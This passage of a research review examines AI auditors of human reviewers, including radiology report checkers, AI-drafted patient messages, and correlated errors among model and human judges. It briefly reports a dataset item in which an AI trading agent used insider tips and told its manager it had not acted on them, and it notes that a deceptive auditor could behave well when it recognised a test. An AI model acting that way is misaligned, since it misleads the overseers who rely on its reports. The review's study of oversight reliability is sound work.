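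Bhatia and colleagues also conclude that their radiologists were highly accurate, because the confirmed misses for each condition came to less than 1% of scans, well below the 3% to 5% they expected. This is weak evidence because the reviewers looked only at flagged cases, and the image programs, at the settings used, had a sensitivity of just 50% to 65%, depending on the condition. The expected figure also seems to cover missed findings of every kind, so it must be higher than the rate for emphysema or rib fractures alone.

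Researchers can also test an AI auditor on errors that people have already found. In *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm*, Kaviani, Digumarthy and colleagues (2022) searched hospital records for chest X-ray reports that doctors had later corrected with an addendum. They ran an image algorithm on 279 of the X-rays, and it detected 96% of the findings that the original reports had missed or placed on the wrong side.

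That result measures sensitivity only for the kinds of error that the algorithm was built to find. Kaviani and colleagues excluded another 302 addenda about things the algorithm couldn't assess, such as hernias, broken collarbones and the position of tubes. If those count as misses, it would have caught about 46% of the errors. The sample also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to see. The study included only X-rays with addenda, so we can't tell from it how often the algorithm would flag sound reports in ordinary use.

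### Language models that proofread reports

A language model can also check a report for contradictions without looking at the scan, though it can't detect a tumour that the radiologist never mentioned. For example, it might find that a fracture is in the left leg in the description but in the right leg in the conclusion, or that a tumour measures 5 cm in one paragraph and 5 mm in another.

Many studies test AI auditing by planting errors in real reports. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) made four faulty versions of each of 256 reports. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the errors and Llama 3.3 detected 54.0%. They did best on recommendations that contradicted the findings, such as an urgent scan for a patient with nothing wrong, and worst on physical impossibilities that any radiologist would spot at once, such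 as "metal calcifications" in the brain. Both models are well behind current ones and had only basic instructions. But the test was easier in one way, because it included no sound reports that a model might wrongly flag.

Including examples in a model's instructions can greatly increase the share of errors it finds. Shen, Wu and colleagues planted errors in Chinese emergency radiology reports for *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026). On a test set with 64 errors, the model DeepSeek-R1 found 60.9% of them without examples and 84.4% when given six sample reports.

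#### Errors that radiologists really made

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones, and test sets usually contain far too many of them. Several recent studies have therefore used mistakes radiologists made in ordinary work. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used errors from a hospital's record of changes to its reports. DeepSeek-R1 found 89% of 1,431 errors. On a smaller set, it found 83%, compared with averages of 80% for junior radiologists and 78% for senior ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

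The researchers removed misdiagnoses and any error that could be verified only by looking at the scan again, so the remaining errors were mostly writing mistakes. They also used models including DeepSeek-R1 to suggest possible errors while preparing the answer key. A senior radiologist made the final decisions, but the key may still be biased towards errors that DeepSeek-R1 is good at finding.

The largest study is *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Two senior radiologists read all 95,582 reports in the main sample without seeing any model's output, and found errors in 4.6% of them. The model Qwen3 caught 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of its flags were correct. Checking each report took the model about six seconds and cost less than half a US cent.

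These figures are impressive, and they include a real measurement of sensitivity. They also come close to an audit of reviewers, because at this hospital a junior radiologist normally drafts each report and a senior one reviews it, so the errors in the final reports had apparently survived that review. But Wang and colleagues defined errors broadly, counting typing mistakes, wrong numbering and confusing punctuation, and did not grade them by how much harm they could do. The model was somewhat weaker at finding contradictions between a report's description and its conclusion, where 75% of its labels were correct.

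Other studies of real reports found much lower precision. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (2026) used 1,000 American reports that hospital staff had not marked as faulty. With a single prompt, only 6.3% of the flags were correct. The researchers then split the task into stages: a small model removed everything except the findings and conclusions, a larger one listed possible errors, and a final prompt reconsidered each one in the context of the whole report. Precision rose to 15.9%, and people had to check fewer than half as many reports. The number of real errors found barely changed, from 12 to 14.

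The table compares four tests on real reports.

| Study | What people checked | Share of flags they confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Every report, flagged or not | 90% |
| Shen and colleagues | The model's output on 800 emergency reports | 56.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | 200 flagged reports | 49.5% or 81.5% |
| *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* | Flagged reports only | 15.9% |

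The third row has two figures because the radiologists who checked the flags often disagreed. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), Sun and colleagues used models trained partly on 1,656 invented reports written by GPT-4, according to HealthDay's *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models Enhance Error ID in Radiology Reports* (2025). Of 200 cases in which the models flagged a real report, both radiologists confirmed the error in 99, and at least one did in 163. The models' flags were therefore correct about half the time if both radiologists must agree, or about four-fifths of the time if one is enough.

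Precision falls when errors are rare, but this explains only part of the spread. If Wang and colleagues' model were run on reports with an error rate of 1.4%, the rate of confirmed errors in the American sample, and kept its sensitivity and specificity, about 70% of its flags would still be correct. Much of the rest of the spread probably comes from what each team counted as an error, because an auditor that may flag misspellings has many more chances to be right than one that must find clinical contradictions. The models, languages and hospitals also differed.

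### Doctors who check AI drafts

In nearly all of these studies, the AI audited ordinary human work. Radiologists read the scans and wrote the reports, and the AI looked for their mistakes. The evidence on how well doctors review AI output comes from experiments that had no AI auditor.

One is the simulation of AI-drafted patient messages mentioned earlier, which Biro and colleagues published in 2025 as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 drafts, four of which contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled a drug's name and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening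 complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error, but at most nine sent the draft unedited. So at least four doctors edited each draft and left the error in. An auditor that treated any edit as a sign of careful review would have passed them.

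#### A heart-sound classifier that stopped working

The other experiment tested whether doctors notice when an AI system malfunctions. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. The paper calls them physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The participants learned at the start that the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

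The researchers had in fact edited its advice by hand. The advice was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They resisted some of the bad advice, since anyone who followed all of it would have scored zero at the end. But only six of the 48 mentioned on their own that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

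Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. This didn't help, although it is often proposed as a way to reduce automation bias because it makes people think about the case first. In the last block, this group scored 52% after seeing the advice, compared with 65% for the group that saw the advice first. Their initial answers had stayed about as accurate, so they were abandoning correct answers to follow a system that was always wrong. Their confidence in their own judgement had fallen faster than their trust in the AI.

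This was a short laboratory task, and real systems rarely fail so quickly or completely. A subtler fault might be even harder to notice. But doctors at work can examine the patient, so they would have more information than a recording and a picture.

### Could an AI auditor have caught these failures?

An AI auditor probably could have caught some of the errors in the patient messages. A proofreader could catch the misspelled drug name. To catch the vaccine error, an auditor would need current guidance, and for the replies about the blood clot and the sick child, it would need to read the patient's original message and work out what the reply should have said. A model given only the reply might not detect a problem, because bland advice about a stomach bug is internally consistent. The radiology proofreaders would have the same difficulty with AI-written reports if the AI invented a finding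 and then repeated it in the conclusion.

The timing of an audit also matters. A radiology department can correct a report about a small nodule a few days later without much harm, but a parent messaging about a child with ketoacidosis needs the right answer within hours. A month-end audit of such messages could show which doctors had missed the danger, but it would come too late to help the patient.

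The heart-sound failure is a different problem, because an auditor could help most by noticing that the classifier has broken. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers could watch for malfunctions with tools that track, among other things, how common a diagnosis is. A simple tool of this kind would have failed in their own experiment. Half the recordings in every block were abnormal, and judging from the numbers of false alarms and misses, the system classified 60%, 70%, 60% and then 50% of the recordings as abnormal in successive blocks. The proportion was therefore exactly right in the last block, even though the system misclassified every recording.

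A better signal would have been how often the doctors' first answers disagreed with the AI's. Suppose doctors working alone are right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. They would disagree with it on about 30% of recordings in the first block and 75% in the last. With 24 people judging ten recordings per block, disagreements would rise from 72 to 180, which an auditor could hardly miss, even without knowing the correct diagnoses.

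The rise alone wouldn't show whether the doctors or the classifier had changed. But all the doctors heard the same recordings, so the auditor could check whether they still agreed with each other. If they did, the classifier had probably changed. The auditor could then look for doctors who had switched from their own answer to the AI's after it began to fail. So making doctors answer before they see the AI's advice may be useful to an auditor, even though it didn't help the doctors. However, answering first takes them longer, and if a system shows its advice immediately, there are no first answers to compare.

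A second classifier could also recheck each recording, as in the radiology audits. This would work if the second classifier stayed reliable when the first one failed, but a copy of the first running on the same faulty equipment would make the same mistakes.

### What edit logs can show

Hospitals already have some of the data for such audits, because electronic record systems log what staff do with AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, the New York study of these logs, found that staff used 12% of the drafts at first and 20% after the hospital improved the AI's instructions. Replies also went out 6.76% faster, although staff took slightly more steps to send them. Doctors preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

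These findings are useful for improving the drafts, but we can't tell from them whether anyone caught a dangerous one, because the study had no record of which drafts were wrong.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that studies of AI-drafted replies commonly measure editing by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the draft into the message the clinician sent. Edit distance is a poor guide to the quality of a review. A clinician who corrects one letter in a drug's name may prevent an injury, while one who makes the greeting warmer and the ending friendlier can change 20 words and leave a false diagnosis in place.

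An auditor could do better by reading the changes. A language model could sort them into changes of medical content and changes of style, then look at drafts where a doctor changed only the style. If the auditor could also recognise faults in the drafts, this would identify doctors who edited a faulty message without fixing it. Otherwise, it would also flag every doctor who had improved the style of a good draft.

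### Checking AI-written notes after a doctor signs them

AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write the notes, give an auditor better evidence because the notes can be checked against the conversation. Errors are common enough to make this worthwhile. *For the record* reports invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes and omissions affecting 3.45% of the sentences in transcripts. About 44% of the invented sentences could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. If these more serious errors were spread evenly across notes, a 30-sentence note would have nearly a one in five chance of containing one before the clinician reviewed it.

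An auditor could compare the signed note with the transcript and look for statements that nobody made and important facts that are missing. The review mentions automated flagging of likely omissions and unsupported content, apparently as a future feature. Unsupported statements should be easier to judge than omissions, because every good note leaves things out. When different AI scribes wrote up the same consultation, only 35.8% of their statements were consistent. An auditor that wrote its own version and flagged every difference would overwhelm the clinic with false alarms, much as the Dutch software did when radiologists wrote terse reports.

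The transcript can be wrong as well. In one test of speech recognition on spoken dental records, an instruction to wear a face mask for at least 16 hours a day was transcribed as a minimum of ten minutes. A note that repeated this error would match its transcript, so an auditor would need the recording to find the mistake. But products vary in how long they keep recordings and transcripts, and the review describes automatic deletion as preferable where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but it also destroys the evidence an auditor would need to judge whether the doctor had checked the note properly.

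None of the studies described here used an AI system to audit clinicians' reviews of AI output after sign-off. The patient-message experiment could supply the material for a small study of this kind. Its 20 doctors each handled 18 drafts, producing 360 replies. Eighty of these began as faulty drafts, and at least 52 still had the error when the doctor had finished. An AI auditor could read all 360 replies alongside the patients' messages, without being told which drafts were faulty. Researchers could then count how many of the remaining errors it found and how many error-free replies it flagged.

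## What happens when the auditor makes the same mistakes as the people and models it checks?

If a reviewer approves a bad output and the auditor also thinks it is fine, the auditor raises no flag and the error goes through with two approvals instead of one. This is *false agreement*, in which two judges accept the same false claim. Its frequency depends on how often each judge misses errors and on their *error correlation*, which measures how much more often they err on the same items than they would by chance.

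### How often will both miss an error?

In a set of bad outputs, the reviewer misses a share p₁ and the auditor misses a share p₂. For each output, E₁ is 1 if the reviewer misses it and 0 otherwise, and E₂ is the same for the auditor. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both miss the output, so its average over the set is the false-agreement rate, FA.

The correlation r between two variables is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance here is FA − p₁p₂, and a variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

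FA = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of bad outputs and an auditor misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same 2% of bad outputs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, that share rises by 4.8 percentage points, to 6.8%. The increase is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of the two error rates (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3). Out of 1,000 bad outputs, the reviewer misses 200. An independent auditor would catch 180 of those, or 90%, while the correlated auditor would catch 132, or 66%.

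Testing the auditor on bad outputs in general would show a sensitivity of 90% in both cases. The drop to 66% appears only when the auditor is tested on bad outputs the reviewer missed, which are the ones an audit is meant to find.

A more accurate auditor helps about as much as a more independent one. The auditor would expose 78% of the reviewer's misses if its own miss rate fell from 10% to 5% and r stayed at 0.4, or if its miss rate stayed at 10% and r fell to 0.2.

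### Sharing errors with the model or with the reviewer

The auditor can share errors with the reviewer, as in this example, or with the model under review. How the reviewer works determines which overlap matters more.

When a doctor judges each AI-drafted reply from her own knowledge, she makes her own kinds of mistake, and it matters whether the auditor makes them too. If she instead accepts whatever the model writes, her mistakes are just the model's. She approves every bad draft, so p₁ is 1 and the formula reduces to FA = p₂. The audit then catches a bad review only if the auditor recognises the model's error.

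An auditor that shares the model's mistakes can miss far more bad reviews than its overall accuracy suggests. Suppose the model and the auditor each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and a doctor approves all of the model's answers. If the model's and auditor's errors were independent, the auditor would accept only 10% of the model's wrong answers. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, both would be wrong on 6.4% of questions, so the auditor would accept 64% of the model's wrong answers and miss the doctor's mistake in approving them.

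These calculations assume the auditor answers the same question from the same information. If it can run the code or look up the current vaccine guidance, it may catch errors it would otherwise have made itself.

### How similar are different models' mistakes?

Models make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

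Models should share more errors than random choice would produce, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone. But the overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In the first set, accuracy predicted shared errors better than having the same developer did.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, because mistakes they shared with the key counted as correct. It also lowered the scores of more accurate models, which lost marks wherever they were right and the key was wrong. An auditor that relied on its own answers would similarly clear reviewers who made the same mistakes it did and flag those who got the same cases right.

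Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of models' mistakes with a score called CAPA:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% by chance (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). If they agree on 91%, they score 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models with close probabilities still count as similar even if their top answers differ.

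Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the others in its group that came from different developers. The models' mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose. Mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

In the same study, nine models marked other models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Models were already known to prefer their own output, and this result extends that preference to similar models. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the small Qwen had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%).

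Those models are now old, but newer ones also share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The overlap may be smaller when models check long pieces of work against a list of requirements. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. If those figures are the proportion of items both models got wrong out of all the items either got wrong, they are fairly close to what independent errors would produce. Two judges that each err independently on 20% of items would overlap by 11%. Many of the errors came from differences in strictness. For instance, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions in coding tasks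 as requirements.

### How similar are people's mistakes to a model's?

People seem to be better than a second model at catching a model's errors, as long as they work without its help. The best evidence comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. The raters judged, for example, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an AI assistant was being deceptive, and whether statements about a culture were true. Three raters judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the human committee's verdict.

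The committees were right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. These scores are low partly because the researchers chose tasks that models found difficult. The errors fell in different places:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

If the errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 13% of items, so people and the model shared many mistakes. But the committees' errors had a correlation of 0.41 with the errors of each of two models, Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, while the correlation between the two models' errors was 0.60. On seven of the eight datasets, the committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate overall.

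This is encouraging for using an AI to audit independent reviewers, because its errors would overlap less with theirs than with another model's. But when exactly one of the two was right, Sonnet was right in 55% of cases and the committee in 45%. If Sonnet had audited the committees by flagging those disagreements, nearly half of its flags would have been wrong.

#### What happened when the model helped

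Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of AI help. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short argument for each. In the second, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| Help | Committee accuracy overall | When that model was wrong | When that model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
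| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the committees corrected far fewer of the model's errors. These figures imply that the correlation between people's errors and the model's rose from about 0.4 to between 0.6 and 0.7. With help, the raters' mistakes were about as similar to a model's as another model's would be.

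In one item, an AI trading agent bought shares after insider tips. It told its manager that it had considered the tips but had not acted directly on them. The dataset labels this message as not deceptive because it disclosed the tips. All three raters who worked alone agreed with the label. Three other raters, who saw Sonnet's arguments for both answers, all called the message deceptive, but they were less confident on average than the first group. The label is debatable, but if it is correct, an auditor from another company might not have helped, because Gemini also got this item wrong.

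Giving raters several answers did not protect them when Sonnet's top choice was wrong. Even when another answer on the list was right, raters on the deception tasks picked it only 11% of the time. They didn't know which answer was Sonnet's top choice, so its arguments probably misled them.

The researchers did not randomly assign people to conditions, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. On two datasets, the assistants also lacked the web search that the models had used for their own answers. On one of these, a set of factual questions, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, probably in part because the advice was worse. But the missing search does not explain why raters rejected 89.7% of detailed unsafe robot plans when working alone, and only 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help.

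An auditor would therefore be least useful where reviewers have already taken advice from a similar model. Shi and colleagues suggest testing AI assistance that shows reviewers evidence without a verdict, or that asks for their judgement first. The DeepMind fact-checking study found some benefit from showing evidence alone.

#### Can software pick the right judge?

A perfect system for choosing between the committee's answer and Sonnet's would have been right on 78.0% of items, nearly 13 points above Sonnet alone. Real systems achieved almost none of this gain. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-model pairings, with several rules for choosing between the answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

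A few combinations did help. On the test items as a whole, one rule raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 68.0%.

The worst losses were on safety tasks. One rule compared agreement among the three raters with agreement among five answers from the model, and chose the more consistent side. Another had a model read the question and decide who should answer it. Across the three datasets on unsafe actions and deception, each rule missed about 59% of the available human corrections, compared with only 3% to 4% on the other five datasets. This was partly because the models were often consistently wrong. On unsafe robot tasks, the consistency rule kept Sonnet's answer on 39 items where Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times and the committee was right.

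When an auditor disagrees with a reviewer, it has to choose between its own judgment and the reviewer's. If it relies on its own judgment whenever it gives the same answer repeatedly, it will flag reviewers who have caught an error that it makes every time.

### Would an auditor from another family help?

An obvious remedy is to use an auditor from a different model family, such as a Llama model to check a Qwen model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* with 15 open models from five families. They had each pair of models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one.

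They obtained each model's verdict in two ways. They asked the model whether the claim was true, and they used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to separate true from false claims using the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). They built probes by two methods and used them for the comparison between families.

| | Same family | Different families |
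|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing families lowered the error correlation with both methods but hardly changed false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the three families that had more than one model, so that the two groups were about equally accurate. With mass-mean probes, the formula's chance term was 4.9% of false claims within families and 5.1% across them, while the correlation term fell from 4.9% to 3.8%. False agreement changed little because mixing families reduced only the correlation term, which was about half of the total.

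False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, so which two models are paired matters far more than whether they come from different families. Gorbett and colleagues recommend measuring both accuracy and shared errors on material similar to that in real use.

Other studies also found that model family is a poor guide to which models make similar errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for two OpenAI models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Pairing a model that was reluctant to reach a verdict with a decisive one diversified errors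 more than pairing models from different families.

Using a different model is still better than retraining the same one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Models can share false alarms as well as misses. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, had people and models label whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. On comments about border control, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 each found hostility about 50 percentage points more often than people did. If one of these models audited the human labels and the other checked its flags, the second would often confirm the first's mistakes.

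### Would a panel help?

A company could also ask several AI judges and go by the majority. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates how much independent evidence such a panel provides with the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is their average error correlation. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

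The nine judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items but were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel scored 72.0% on this dataset and its best member 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%, although finding the best member requires knowing the right answers.

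The reference standard was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be legitimate disagreement with that majority. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel of models was worth only 2.67 independent votes. Human panels were worth an estimated 4.0 to 5.8. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) also proves that the average correlation between judges' errors does not determine how often all the judges are wrong at once. For example, if three judges are each wrong half the time and their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong on one item in eight. But if on every item either exactly one judge is wrong or all three are, with the four possible patterns equally likely, then all three are wrong on one item in four. Each judge is still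 wrong half the time, and the errors of any two judges are still uncorrelated.

Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 (5.2%) that none of them solved. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on few problems, and newer models would probably solve some of them. But whatever the rate, voting among models cannot produce a correct answer that none of them gave.

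Even when one model on a panel is right, the majority may outvote it. On 98.4% of questions in the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Some evidence favours panels. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among several models was better than a single model at picking out correct answers on all seven benchmarks. But the single model was choosing among its own answers. The result is therefore a good reason to keep the auditor separate from the model under review, but weaker evidence that a panel would beat one good, separate auditor.

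A panel can also be used to decide which approvals need more evidence. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates where judges are likely to accept the same false claim, then checks those approvals against outside sources. For example, if a panel of auditors approved a doctor's reply about vaccines, this kind of system could still check the reply against the guidance.

### Reading activations instead of answers

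A model's activations sometimes contain information about a claim's truth that doesn't appear in its answer. Gorbett and colleagues therefore compared false agreement between pairs of probes with false agreement between the same models' text answers.

The models answered "yes" too often, which by itself produces false agreement, so the researchers first adjusted the text verdicts to accept as many claims as the probes did. False agreement was then 13.3% for text and 9.1% for mass-mean probes. The chance term was 9.3% for text and 5.4% for the probes, while the correlation term differed little, at 4.0% and 3.7%. The probes helped because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the text answers.

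The probes had also been trained on labelled examples, while the models that gave the text answers had not, so part of the gain may come from the labels. Probing requires access to the auditor's internals, and it can't reveal anything about a human reviewer's thinking.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Some shared errors are detectable even when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two judges that each accept both must share an error.

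The false-agreement rate is at least the share of pairs in which both judges accept both the true and the false claim. The researchers call this minimum the consistency floor. Suppose two judges see 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If they also both accept the true claim in six of those ten, the floor is 6% and the actual rate is 10%.

In the other four pairs, at least one judge accepted only the false claim. If both did, their verdicts are consistent and look the same as if both had accepted only the true claim. The verdicts alone can't distinguish these two cases, because every verdict would be the same if the other claim were the true one.

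After the researchers corrected for the habit of saying "yes", the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of false agreement between text answers, depending on the dataset, and 5% to 77% between probes. The floor was least informative for judges that rarely contradicted themselves, whose remaining errors were mostly consistent. A low floor is therefore poor evidence that two judges rarely share errors.

A company could run this check on the model under review and a proposed auditor before using them together. It would need reliable pairs of opposites, which are easy to write for numbers but hard to write for medical replies. "This child needs urgent care" and "This child can wait until tomorrow" might both be wrong if the child needs care this evening. Accepting both would still be a contradiction, but the floor is guaranteed only if one of them is true.

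### Checking the approvals with low confidence

If two judges agree, a person could still recheck the cases where they seem least sure. Gorbett and colleagues ranked claims that two probes both accepted by how close the less confident probe was to changing its verdict. The ranking had a 0.77 chance of placing a false claim above a true one with logistic probes and a 0.71 chance with mass-mean probes, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

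Among the 10% of accepted claims with the lowest confidence, 23% were false, compared with 10% in a random sample. Rechecking only those low-confidence claims would find more than twice as many false claims per check as rechecking at random, but it would miss about 77% of the false claims that were accepted.

The researchers also trained a detector on known false agreements. With mass-mean probes, it scored 0.82 when the training examples came from the same dataset as the test examples, but only 0.64 when they came from other datasets. A team auditing a new kind of work would have no known false agreements from that work at first, so it would do better to rank by confidence.

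Confidence may become less useful if the auditor learns from another model's labels. Hakimi and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect hostile comments, using labels from either people or models. They then checked how many of each classifier's errors came with confidence above 90%:

| Source of training labels | Share of errors made with over 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| People | 2–14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11–30% |
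| Qwen3.5 | 21–39% |

If a moderation team rechecked every verdict with confidence of 90% or lower, it would see at least 86% of the errors from the classifiers trained on human labels, but as few as 61% of the errors from those trained on Qwen's labels.

The classifiers in the lower two rows were each trained on 24,774 labels, compared with 3,800 for the human-trained classifiers, so the extra data may have contributed to their confidence. The GPT-trained classifiers were more accurate than the human-trained ones in three of four comparisons. A team could reasonably prefer them, but if it kept a confidence threshold chosen for a human-trained classifier, more of their mistakes would go unchecked.

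## Where does auditing people with AI become circular?

People check AI output because they can't yet rely on it unchecked. Using another AI system to judge how well they checked seems to assume the reliability that the checking was meant to establish. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "potential circularity" of this sort in medicine, where a model that grades answers may favour the ones it wrote.

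The strongest reply to the circularity objection is that an auditor can be useful without being trustworthy. Its flags must be right more often than random picks, and someone must be able to check them against something other than the auditor. Suppose 4% of reviews are bad, and a mediocre auditor flags 60% of those and 10% of the sound ones. One flag in five is then correct, so rereading flagged reviews finds five times as many bad ones per review as rereading at random. Some flags require no trust in the auditor. If it reports that a function opens files in "/safedir-old", a developer can run the function to check.

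This reply works only when the auditor flags something. When it flags nothing, there is nothing to run, and a company that cuts its human checks for that reason is relying on the auditor's unchecked judgment. The reasoning also becomes circular again if the 60% in the example comes from the auditor's own verdicts, or from people who have already read them. And if the worry is that models might deliberately mislead people, a good record on tests is less reassuring, because a deceptive auditor could behave well whenever it recognised a test.

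Auditing people with AI becomes circular when the outside check is lost, not simply because AI does the auditing. A company can lose that check when it measures the auditor, trains the next model, or selects or rewards its reviewers.

### Measurement: the auditor helps write its own answer key

Suppose an AI auditor flags 100 human reviews as bad, and 40 of them are. If the company counts every flagged review as bad, the auditor's precision is 100% by definition. Most companies would ask a person to check the flags. But if that person reads the auditor's argument first, then confirms the 40 correct flags and accepts half of the 60 false ones, 70 flags will look correct. OpenAI's 24% figure for CriticGPT may be inflated in the same way.

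People give in to suggestions, and this can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label quotes from recorded community conversations, including discussions of COVID-19 vaccines in New York. The workers chose from a list of themes, such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

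The workers who saw the models' suggestions adopted many of them, which changed the overall distribution of labels. When the researchers scored the models against these labels instead of the ones from people working alone, F1 rose by as much as 0.56 for some themes. The scores rose because the suggestions had influenced the labels, not because the models had improved.

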